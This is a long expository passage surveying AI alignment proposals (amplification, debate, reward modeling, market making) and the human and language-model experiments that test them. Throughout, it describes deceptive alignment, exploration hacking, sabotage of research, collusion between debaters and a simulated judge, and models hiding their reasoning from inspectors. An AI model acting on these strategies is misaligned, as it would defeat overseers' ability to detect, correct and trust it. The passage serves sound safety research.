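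Hubinger's overview applies these criteria to amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate, and *AI safety via market making* applies them to the fourth scheme. The ratings are one researcher's judgments from 2020, based on arguments about how training might go and almost no measurements. Hubinger also warns that he analyzes his own versions of the schemes, which their inventors might not endorse. Each version adds some method for preventing or catching inner alignment failures.

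### Playing along during training

Hubinger discusses deceptive alignment more than any other inner alignment failure. A deceptively aligned model does what training rewards only because it expects that training would otherwise change its objective. Whether a model has any reason to do this depends on how far ahead it looks. Reinforcement learning divides a model's experience into episodes made up of steps. In debate, an episode is one debate and a step is one statement.

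*Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, gives the example of a model whose objective is to reach green arrows, although its training rewards something else. Suppose the model expects 100 more episodes of training and then 10,000 episodes of use, with one arrow in each. If it goes for the arrows at once, training soon changes its objective, and it reaches at most 100. If it does what training rewards until training ends, it keeps its objective and can reach 10,000. A model whose objective is only to reach the arrow in the current episode gains nothing by waiting. A model that can't tell training from use might gamble by going for the arrow in some fraction of episodes.

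Hubinger thinks that training could easily produce such models. A model can learn to do what training rewards in three ways. It can acquire the intended objective itself. It can learn to pursue whatever some part of its knowledge of the world describes as the objective, much as a duckling follows whatever it has identified as its mother, even if that is a human caretaker. Or it can keep a different objective, work out what training rewards, and do that as a means to its own objective. The first two require training to get the objective, or the model's reference to it, exactly right. The third works with almost any long-term objective. Hubinger calls the argument speculation, but thinks it strong enough that researchers should take the problem seriously until they have a good reason not to.

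Rewarding a model separately for each episode does not guarantee that it will care about each episode separately. Hubinger expects that a model that has learned to value going through blue doors will also value going through the ones in later episodes, once it discovers that they exist.

### Checking one step or a whole episode

Deception is hard to look for directly because a deceptive model would try to hide it. Hubinger instead looks for a property that an inspector can check and that no deceptive model has. Per-episode myopia would be enough, since a model that ignores later episodes has no reason to pretend to be aligned now to gain something in them. But even a myopic debater has reason to plan several statements ahead within a debate, so an inspector who finds planning has to work out whether any of it extends into the next debate.

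Per-step myopia rules out all planning ahead, so the inspector only has to find out whether the model plans over several steps, not how far ahead it plans. Hubinger considers this much easier. But the stricter condition also excludes more models, so it is useful only if enough capable models can meet it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he raises the unresolved concern that a model selected for myopia might learn powerful long-term planning by imitation.

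In his proposals, the inspector is usually Amp(M), the human with the model's help, using transparency tools that show some of a network's internal workings. He describes two ways to use the inspections. In one, intermittent oversight, Amp(M) inspects the model each time a new version becomes the target for imitation. The inspector's assistant is then at least as strong as any model whose assisted answers M has learned to copy. But M may have become stronger than its targets by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and it may already be hiding something when it is inspected.

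Relaxed adversarial training makes the inspection part of training. M learns its usual task and also learns to lower Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability that M will do something catastrophic. This could steer M away from deception before it develops, but it could also teach M to pass the inspection without having the property the inspection is meant to confirm.

### How the schemes compare

The table gives Hubinger's assessment of each scheme. "Usefulness" stands for performance competitiveness.

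| Scheme | Outer alignment | Inner alignment | Training cost | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Depends on whether HCH behaves well | Allows per-step myopia | Promising for language and decisions, less so for motor control | Depends on whether people can split the important tasks |
| Approval-based amplification | Hard to establish, since models may game approval | Allows per-step myopia, but rewards fooling the inspector | Feedback may be richer than imitation | May produce better ideas than people would, or convincing bad ones |
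| Recursive reward modeling | Hard to establish, since nobody knows the limit | May allow only per-episode myopia | Needs feedback but no demonstrations | Can learn long-term strategies |
| Debate | Depends on whether honesty wins | Needs per-episode myopia; debaters inspect each other | Self-play is efficient, but human verdicts are scarce | Strong in theory, but only answers questions |
| Market making | At least as good as debate | Allows per-step myopia, but two models need alignment | Probably affordable, but untested | At least as good as debate, but only answers questions |

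Imitation suits per-step myopia because M's loss for each answer depends only on how far that answer is from the assisted human's, not on what happens afterward. Myopia protects the usefulness of amplification as well as its safety. A model that looked ahead might give simple, uninformative answers to subquestions, because a person who receives such answers is easier to predict. If M replied "unclear" to everything, for example, the human's final answer might also be "unclear", and M could copy it perfectly.

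Approval-based amplification also rewards each answer separately, so it allows the same check. But it rewards M for any answer that H approves of, including one that fools H, and H relies on M's help to inspect M. Hubinger worries that M could learn to hide facts from H or to obscure its own internal workings. He also thinks that training M to give information H finds helpful might make it better at assisting with inspections.

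Except in the one-step version described earlier, recursive reward modeling trains the agent to collect reward over a whole episode, so the agent has to plan. Another problem is that agents that care about more than their own episodes may each prefer a different final result and use their positions in the chain to get it. For instance, an assistant that reports on a novel could slant its report towards the kind of novel it prefers. On the other hand, reward modeling might train assistants to use transparency tools better than imitation could.

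Debate has the same difficulty with planning, because the judge gives a verdict only at the end. It also makes deception harder to define, because the second debater may have to defend an answer it considers wrong. A rule against insincere arguments would therefore forbid debate itself.

### Inspecting the opponent

In Hubinger's version of debate, a debater, Alice, can win by using transparency tools to show the judge evidence of dangerous reasoning inside her opponent, Bob. With cross-examination, she can question and inspect Bob as he was when he made a particular claim, before he knew how the debate would develop.

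It is hard to teach the debaters what to look for, because examples of catching a deceptive model require a deceptive model, which the scheme is supposed to avoid producing. Hubinger adds in the interview that the same training could teach debaters to hide their lack of myopia from one another.

Market making can also use this method. Each argument comes with a snapshot of the adversary from when it wrote the argument, and the adversary can question or inspect the snapshot in the next round. Suppose M predicts 0.50, and a lie moves the prediction to 0.80. If the snapshot reveals that its author knew the claim was false, the adversary can report this, move the prediction back to 0.50 and earn 0.30. After enough such cases, M learns that H will eventually disregard the lie, so its prediction stays at 0.50 and the lie earns nothing. This discourages only lies that an inspection can expose, not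 false arguments that the adversary believes.

It also doesn't keep M honest, and M is the model people will use. Hubinger therefore has H inspect both M and the adversary with M's help, and adds a penalty to the loss of either model if that model seems not to be myopic. This requires training M on many questions that matter for inspections.

Prediction alone does not make M myopic, because a model could choose self-fulfilling predictions if its predictions can influence the outcome. Hubinger wants M to answer as if its prediction had no effect on the outcome, and he relies on the inspection to ensure this.

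Market making has two models to align, while the basic forms of debate and amplification have one. Designers could also add a separate inspector to debate, so Hubinger regards per-step myopia as market making's main advantage for inner alignment. But this advantage depends on how one defines myopia, as his dispute with Rohin Shah about the coins showed.

### Does one-step training produce a myopic model?

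Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in an online post that training a model one step at a time does little to make it think one step at a time. Let F(s, a) be the approval that a judge gives to action a in situation s. For any such F, there is a reward that would lead a far-sighted agent to the same best actions:

R(s, a) = F(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in the next situation),

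where γ is the weight the agent puts on the next step. The subtracted term cancels what the agent can expect to gain later, so the total value of the action is F(s, a) again. For example, let γ be 1, and suppose that the judge gives an action 0.9 and the best action after it 0.8. The first action then earns a reward of 0.1 and leads to a situation worth 0.8, which makes 0.9 in total.

The two kinds of training can therefore reward the same behavior. A useful judge approves of actions that will turn out well, and an agent that predicts this approval accurately may have to think about the future too. Ngo also pointed out that one-step feedback is harder to give. If an agent sends an email, the judge has to decide immediately whether it was a good idea, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning the judge can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent.

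Shah agreed that one-step training need not produce a myopic model, but still defended it because he thinks a small mistake in a reward function can give a catastrophic strategy a high reward, whereas a small mistake in approval is unlikely to. He cited a boat-racing agent that learned to go in circles, which a person approving each action would not have approved. Ngo replied that a person who watched that closely could have corrected the reward as well.

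They disagreed mainly about how the judge decides what to approve. Ngo expected that, for an agent capable of new strategies, the judge would have to predict each action's outcome and rate it. The judge would then be open to the same manipulation as someone who gives rewards. Shah thought that a judge with enough help could be more capable than the agent, and could assess its actions in other ways. Ngo accepted that the answer depends on what happens during amplification.

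Hubinger said he cares much more about how a model thinks than about how it was trained. He also considers imitation an exception to Ngo's argument, because nobody evaluates what M's answer will lead to. Ngo then asked how a model that tries to match HCH would differ from one that pursues HCH's goal. If HCH plans for the long term, both models have to reproduce its plans, and their answers during training could be identical, so an inspector would have to look inside the models to tell them apart.

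### What imitation and reinforcement learning cost

Paul Christiano's point that copying an expert can be harder than doing the expert's task also matters for training cost, because he expects that models will never have enough capacity to copy the assisted human exactly. Language models face a further difficulty because they produce an answer one piece at a time, and predicting the next piece can be harder than producing a whole answer. For example, a person can choose two large primes, multiply them, and write the product followed by the primes. A model that learns to predict this text reads the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes.

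Christiano thought a better method of imitation might avoid such problems, but otherwise saw no benefit in avoiding reinforcement learning. Hubinger was more hopeful about imitation. In 2020, he pointed to the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI language models that learned by predicting text. He expected imitation to be competitive for tasks such as general decision-making, and much less so for fine motor control. That would be enough if the most valuable uses of advanced AI are tasks like general decision-making. The interview also covers the difficulty of collecting answers from people who consult a model.

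The training cost of approval-based amplification depends on how much the model can learn from each judgment. People usually find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, so approval might teach a model more efficiently. But a language model can automatically compute the distance between two answers, which also gives a detailed signal that is easier to use in training than approval.

Recursive reward modeling also needs only feedback, but it has to work for many poorly defined tasks because each agent needs assistants. Debate can use self-play, which has succeeded in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. A program can score those games, but a debate needs a person to judge it, or a model that predicts the person's verdict. Hubinger expects that developers can train both models in market making by adapting existing language models. Shah's objection about long transcripts also applies to market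 making, which becomes expensive if the judge isn't allowed to rely on M's predictions.

Hubinger first judged debate more useful in theory than approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling, because the best results he cited for those two at the time reached only NP. His later proofs, described earlier, made the gap much smaller, and even before them he doubted that it would matter much for real models.

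In the interview, he said he was probably most optimistic about imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training. He considered debate's outer alignment more questionable because the opinion a person forms after hearing every argument is harder to analyze than a tree of people.

A commenter replying to Ngo's advice on careers in AI alignment asked how capable a model could become under each scheme before it turned deceptive, and would bet that debate and recursive reward modeling had the lowest limit. To the commenter, imitative amplification seemed plausibly safer, but only to the extent that it was less efficient. If distillation made it efficient, the commenter expected the safety of imitation to disappear. Nobody in the discussion offered a measurement of the limit.

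The commenter also doubted that inspection would be enough to make debate work. A debater with access to a model's internals can expose deception, but it has a reason to do so only if it is really trying to win, which was the point in dispute. Another participant thought training could plausibly make debaters try to win, as long as it kept them from cooperating. The first commenter answered that preventing cooperation was essentially the whole problem. Another reply proposed a lower standard, that debate only has to work until it has aligned a system that can solve alignment for its successor.

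Hubinger later became less confident that HCH would be useful enough. In the comments under his post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), he wrote that HCH was probably not dangerous but likely not capable enough, and that he wanted a more powerful objective that was still myopic. A commenter asked whether any sufficiently powerful objective could be myopic. If none can, only weaker systems could have the main safety advantage of imitation.

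### Exploration and continued training

A correct debate game is only one part of the argument that UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, sketched in 2025 for the safety of a model trained by debate. The model in the sketch does AI research inside a company, and the danger is that it will sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four parts:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
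2. A model that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. In use, the fraction of errors stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to a disaster.

Obfuscated arguments and biased judges threaten the second part. The first part depends on what UK AISI calls exploration. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a strategy only if the model tries it, so a debater could deliberately avoid some good counterarguments to keep training from reinforcing them, which is called exploration hacking. This resembles playing along because the debater must care about more than the current debate. Otherwise it would use its best argument.

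Developers would need evidence that the model is not passing up much reward in this way, and nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. One suggestion is to take many samples from a trusted model and use the best ones to estimate how much improvement exploration should bring. Another is to hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. UK AISI prefers this problem to detecting scheming in general, because the amount of reward a model passes up is easier to define than its intentions. But UK AISI expects the solution to require new methods of looking inside models, so this approach, like Hubinger's, probably depends on better transparency tools.

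Imitation should be less exposed to exploration hacking, because M receives the assisted human's answer regardless of what M would have tried. A far-sighted M could still weaken that answer through the help it gives the human. If a model replaces the human judge in debate, there is a second model to align, and debate loses its advantage over market making of having only one. UK AISI warns that this simulated judge could deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

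In the third part of the argument, training continues while the model is in use. The model works in a data center with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do research that would take humans one or two weeks. It then sends out a paper, and the developers reset the data center. Debates assess each action the model takes, and regular retraining keeps its incentives the same. The finished paper has to pass n separate debates. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of passing a false paper, five debates would all pass it only 0.03% of the time, but repeating the debate would not help if all five shared a blind spot.

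The fourth part requires a setting in which no single decision can do much harm. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the delay before retraining, and T the number of decisions. Compared with an aligned system, the total loss then grows no faster than

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T.

The first term covers mistakes that retraining corrects, and the second covers those that the debate game fails to catch. If the number of decisions increases a hundredfold, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold. Over a long period, the rate of mistakes that the debate game misses therefore matters most.

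UK AISI treats these remaining errors as if a hostile model had chosen each one. A model that takes 5,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% takes five bad actions on average. The argument holds only if successful sabotage requires many more than that within one period. Continued training could make the model more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. The model could also use statements that are misleading without being false, or find a way to coordinate across resets.

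UK AISI does not consider the argument strong with current techniques, and it applies only where individual errors do little harm. Where one action could cause a disaster, retraining would come too late, so developers would need assurance that a model that behaved well in training will keep doing so afterwards. Hubinger hoped to solve this problem by verifying that the model is myopic.

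## Experiments with human participants

Many of the arguments about the four schemes depend on whether people can find good subquestions, check a single step of an argument, or tell an honest expert from a dishonest one. Researchers can study these abilities without training a model, by having people play the roles of both the models and the judge.

### A relay of programmers

From September to November 2018, Ought, a research organization that studied factored cognition, had programmers work on problems in ten-minute turns, as Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The first player received a puzzle from the website Project Euler that required both mathematics and programming, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this work took over the shared notes and code.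 The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem working alone. They did not rigorously measure solo work, so they conclude only that the relay was probably less efficient. The success rate was low partly because most problems received little time. The volunteers took 288 ten-minute turns, so each problem received an average of about seven turns, or 72 minutes.

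More turns did not always help. In one relay, 41 players made substantial progress but never found a one-line bug in the code. One player recalled sometimes spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. That player made the most progress when the notes gave a next step that the player could do without knowing the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The strong version of factored cognition requires people to find such steps, so the game is mainly relevant to amplification. But it is a loose test, because each player could see the whole problem and inherited one long document, whereas a person in HCH receives a short question and returns a short answer. Ought (2018) described the project as a way to see how people decompose problems when the software doesn't enforce a tree of questions and answers. Ought also built an app called Mosaic for experiments with such trees.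 Goldhaber later commented that the relay settled little about factored cognition, because he couldn't tell whether the failures came from the problems, the teams or the software.

### Judging one step at a time

Ought (2020) next tested whether people could check someone else's decomposition. An expert, in practice an Ought employee, read a Roger Ebert movie review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotes, even if it was false. A second expert added quotes from the review to undermine the argument.

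Participants judged one step without seeing the review or the other steps. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and the quotes for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. For comparison, some participants saw the main claim alone, and others saw it with quotes but no subclaims.

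| What participants judged | Claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | True claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 | 2 | 23 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 11 | 9 | 16 | 65% |
| Separate steps, with subclaims and quotes | 11 | 10 | 14 | 69% |

The first two rows cover 51 claims, and the last covers 49. The quotes seem to have helped, but Ought could not show that splitting the argument into subclaims added anything. The difference between the last two rows is small, and some participants in the last row had more text to read.

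Even these figures are generous, because Ought chose the cutoffs for accepting a step after seeing the data. In the last row, a step passed if nearly all the estimates for it were above 23%. If a step instead passes when the 25th percentile of its estimates is above 50%, accuracy falls to 59%. Participants disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe claims, including false ones.

Requiring every step to pass also makes it easy to reject a true claim. Participants accepted only about 42% of true claims. Since the arguments had 4.2 steps on average, this is roughly the rate we would expect if participants passed each step of a true argument 81% of the time and their errors were independent.

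Some of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. Several remarks in the review made their age clear, but no short quote did. In another case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad about a banned film's political message, but the subclaims established only that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading. The second expert could not point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals. Ought suggested letting the second expert make claims in rebuttals, which would bring the method closer to debate.

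The experiment mainly tests the weak version of factored cognition, which debate relies on, because the participants only had to check the steps. But a debate judge usually sees the whole exchange, while these participants worked in isolation, as people in HCH do. Ought's employees also knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims that suited two-level arguments, so the results may not apply to claims that need longer chains of inference.

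### The dispute over decomposition

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 post that the relay had failed just as anyone with experience of real companies would expect. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work, until one person ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and debate to an extremely long jury trial. He called the post a rant and said it gave his intuitions, not his considered view.

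Wentworth's argument rests more on examples from ordinary work than on Ought's experiments. When a business owner and a lawyer draft a contract together, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a much better one. Businesses have had good reason to solve this problem for centuries, and he doesn't think they have solved it. He accepts that some work splits well, as on an assembly line. But he thinks a scheme based on decomposition could fail at aligning AI if there is even one subproblem that people cannot split without missing something crucial.

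Rohin Shah replied that he had predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played. For one hard problem, he had guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would need alone, because explaining a problem to the next person is difficult. He would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns. He also recalled that Ought deliberately focused on the hardest cases. If supporters of decomposition also expected the relay to fail, its failure is only weak evidence for Wentworth's view over theirs.

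Shah also gave reasons why a tree of AI models might do better than a company. Copies of one model should have less office politics. Designers could work out a detailed method of cooperation once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. He thought the relay players could also have done much better if they had agreed on a method in advance. Wentworth accepted the point about shared methods but said that if amplification depends on them, testing them on people should be a high priority.

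Much of the remaining disagreement was about why organizations waste effort. Wei Dai pointed out that economists generally explain this by assuming that people in an organization want different things, which copies of one person would not. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a group house that spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating what its members could do. The members trusted each other, but the negotiations became much easier once they agreed to pay the house a fee for each risk they took. The fee conveyed information that took a lot of work to explain. Dai replied that this work might matter less in HCH, where labor is free and unlimited, though he was skeptical of HCH overall.

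A commenter who had worked on engineering teams raised the objection most relevant to amplification. They argued that ten people can design a better device than one, but only by constantly explaining their parts to each other. A problem with a laser, for example, may be easiest to solve by changing the software. The commenter expected the project to fail if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it. Shah's reasons don't fully answer this objection, since even identical copies with the same goal may lack the context they need.

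### Debates between people

Beth Barnes told Filan that debate is much easier than HCH to study with people. For an HCH tree with 30 questions, researchers need 30 people, because those at different points in the tree shouldn't know the whole context. A debate needs two debaters and a judge.

In the 2019 research by Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI, one debater defended the right answer to a question and the other defended a wrong one. The first debates had few rules, and the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They would then compare the workers' verdicts with the workers' guesses before reading anything, and with their answers after reading a single explanation, which could be right or wrong.

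Barnes and colleagues gave up this plan partly because the workers rushed. But the debates also failed with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Instead of making a statistical comparison, the researchers then aimed for judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes. They settled on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

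Barnes and colleagues changed the rules whenever a dishonest strategy worked. Dishonest debaters often pretended not to understand a question, or repeated their best argument instead of defending its weak point, so the researchers made each round focus on one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by framing the problem first and leaving the honest debater to attack that framing. To prevent this, the new rules have both debaters make their own case at the same time before either can object.

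These rules made ambiguous wording more useful to a dishonest debater. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills out. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air. The ice alone does displace more water, but water spills only if the ice and air together displace more, and they don't. The dishonest debater could answer each objection by switching to whichever meaning helped.

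Cross-examination makes a debater choose a meaning before knowing which objection is coming. The rule calls for questioning a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues approximated it. If a debater gave an unexpected answer, the debaters returned to the earlier round with that answer fixed and continued from there. Barnes and colleagues also proposed teams of two, in which a partner who had not heard the later rounds would answer the same question, but they had not tested this.

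Cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but Barnes and Christiano's later games revealed obfuscated arguments, which these rules do not prevent. The games test debate's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They are better at finding failures than at measuring success, because one reliable dishonest strategy is enough to show that a set of rules doesn't work. But the researchers mostly tried the rules among themselves and kept changing them, and Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work.

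### Two advocates or one

In 2022, Alicia Parrish, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that short debates did not help readers answer questions about a text. Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi, David Rein and colleagues had more success in 2023 with live exchanges and experienced participants. Bowman (2023) describes their study in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*.

The questions were about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. Each question had two possible answers, and a quick search of the story was not enough to choose between them. The debaters, hired largely from New York University's debate team, could read the whole story. The judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted, but could ask them questions before giving a probability for each answer. Judges were supposed to stay near 50% unless one side had made a fully satisfactory case.

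The comparison condition was consultancy, in which the judge talks to only one expert, the consultant. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael explains that the consultant is equally likely to have to defend the right or the wrong answer, and that consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback. The consultant has some reason to cooperate, because a judge who notices evasion can choose the other answer.

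In the later stages of the study, debate judges chose the right answer about 84% of the time, roughly 10 percentage points more than judges in consultancy. The debates were also 68% as long as the consultancies, since a judge with a single consultant has to ask about everything the consultant might be leaving out. But debate judges confidently chose the wrong answer in 6% or 7% of cases. Bowman finds this worrying because the participants had practiced for several hours a week over several months, and he sees no easy way to make the method much more reliable.

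The result supports one part of the case for debate, that an opponent helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. It gives little evidence about whether debate helps with questions that humans could not answer on their own. The judges lacked only information and could have answered the questions by reading the story. A very long debate would eventually have quoted all of it to them. Bowman also notes that this form of debate cannot help when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, a case that the original proposal by Irving and colleagues was meant to cover.

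A model in training can play far more debates than a student can in a few months of practice, and it can adopt any strategy that wins, so it may find ways to mislead judges that nobody on the debate team thought of. It may also become better at exposing misleading arguments. An experiment with people can show that a set of rules fails against human liars, but success against them does not show that the rules will work in training.

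None of these studies tested the same people on the same questions under both amplification and debate. The 69% accuracy on movie reviews and the 84% on stories therefore don't show which scheme works better, especially since only the debate participants had months of practice. Researchers could compare the schemes by using the same stories for both, with each person in the amplification tree reading one passage. If each tree had 30 questions, people would have to fill 3,000 roles for 100 stories, compared with 300 for debate. Each person in a tree would also have to know nothing about the rest of the story. Ought had too few participants to prevent people from judging several steps of the same argument, even when arguments had only four or five steps.

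## Experiments with language models

In 2018, language models were too weak to debate usefully, according to Quanta Magazine, so Irving and colleagues relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment. In the experiment, debaters revealed details of an image to a judge who had too little information to classify it well. Christiano and colleagues likewise tested amplification on small algorithmic problems.

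### Amplification on five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to answer questions about randomly generated structures. The script that stood in for the human could look up single facts about a structure but never saw all of it. The tasks were:

- finding where an item ends up after many applications of the same rearrangement of 64 items;
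- working out the value of a variable that depends on other variables, in a list of 64 definitions;
- adding up a function's values over all the inputs that match a pattern;
- finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links;
- finding the label that belongs to the cluster containing a given point.

The rearrangement task shows how the training signal builds up. Let σ(x) be the place where item x goes after one application. To find where x goes after five, the script asks M where x goes after two, asks M where the resulting item goes after two more, and looks up the last step itself:

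σ⁵(x) = σ(σ²(σ²(x))).

Questions about two or three applications need only lookups, so M can learn to answer them from the script alone. The script then uses M's answers for four to seven applications, and so on up to 63. Accuracy drops slightly at each level because every training target depends on more than one answer from M. If M gets 99% of the questions at one level right and its errors are independent, both answers the script needs are right about 98% of the time.

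For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained a similar model directly on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. This is close to the best result one could expect, since the comparison model had the correct answers from the start.

The network task is a useful test of the worry about circular questions. To find the first step on the shortest route from x to y, the script asks M that same question. It then gets another candidate, either by asking M again or by picking a random neighbor of x. If both candidates are neighbors of x, it keeps the one M estimates is closer to y. M could in principle keep confirming its own mistake, but the random picks introduce alternatives. Each point has only two outgoing links on average, so the better candidate soon turns up, whereas a judge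 planning a transit system would not have such a short list of options.

The experiment shows that a model can learn from targets that depend on its own changing answers. It does not establish whether people could supply the decompositions, a question Ought's studies examined.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

To test debate, researchers need questions whose answers they know but that the judge can't answer alone. The usual solution is sandwiching, which Julian Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. A non-expert supervises an AI system with the help of a method such as debate, and researchers check whether the non-expert does as well as an expert. Often the "expert" is someone who has read a short story that the non-expert hasn't.

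Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues used this design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), but replaced the 2023 study's student debaters with language models. Human judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as the consultants got more persuasive.

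Michael points out a problem with the consultancy result. The AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, and the consultant had to defend the wrong answer in half the cases. A judge that believes right and wrong consultants equally often has an accuracy of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%,

which is no better than guessing. Consultancy may therefore have looked bad partly because the judge was gullible. Samuel Arnesen led a follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), with a better-calibrated judge and additional forms of consultancy. Debate was still the only method in which stronger arguers made the judge significantly more accurate.

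These studies share a confound, because the debaters can read the story and the judge can't. In the eight-number example, if the judge can add any list but can't see this one, the debaters only have to quote the numbers for the judge to add. If the judge can instead see the list but add only two numbers at a time, the debaters have to break the sum into steps the judge can check. Neither judge can give the total alone, but only the second needs help with reasoning. Hiding the story creates the first situation, whereas the case for using debate to supervise much more capable systems depends mostly on the second.

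Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal review evidence in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. This suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues at DeepMind tested debate in mathematics, coding and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They found smaller gains over consultancy on these tasks, and when no text was hidden from the judges, debate did not consistently help them do better than answering directly.

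### Debates about a problem the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the whole problem and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote the answer and argued for it. The same model also played a critic, which said whether it agreed and why. In the consultancy baseline, only the proposer argued. No model had to defend an answer it considered wrong, which removes another reason consultancy had looked weak in some earlier comparisons.

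The problems were 976 programming tasks, whose solutions a program can check by running tests, and 120 abstract visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in score, debate against consultancy |
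|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points, not significant |

Where debate helped, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many right answers as before. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

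Elasky and colleagues say debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict as judge, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it often summarized the critic's disagreement instead of checking it.

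With five pairings, other explanations remain possible. In a later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add a mathematics setting and say that debate helps when the judge's capability is above a certain threshold. That threshold can't simply be a success rate on the task, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of its puzzles alone and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and did not. But the puzzles are much harder, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

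Rebuttals made almost no difference. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's opening statement, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. The theoretical case for debate relies on long exchanges that gradually narrow a disagreement. These results give no evidence that such exchanges help, but they don't rule it out, because the exchanges tested had only two rounds and the models weren't trained to debate.

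Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also used no hidden text, but tested people as well as models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. The non-expert human judges chose between two claims before and after reading a debate. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic.

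Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a statistically significant increase, and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, among people who questioned a single consultant. But the debate group started ten percentage points lower, so its final accuracy was only about nine points higher, a much smaller gap than the difference in improvement. An accuracy of 57.6% on questions with two options is also far too low for a reliable training signal. Across the conditions with debates between models, keeping only the judgments that people were at least 85% confident in raised accuracy to 75% but discarded nearly three quarters of the judgments.

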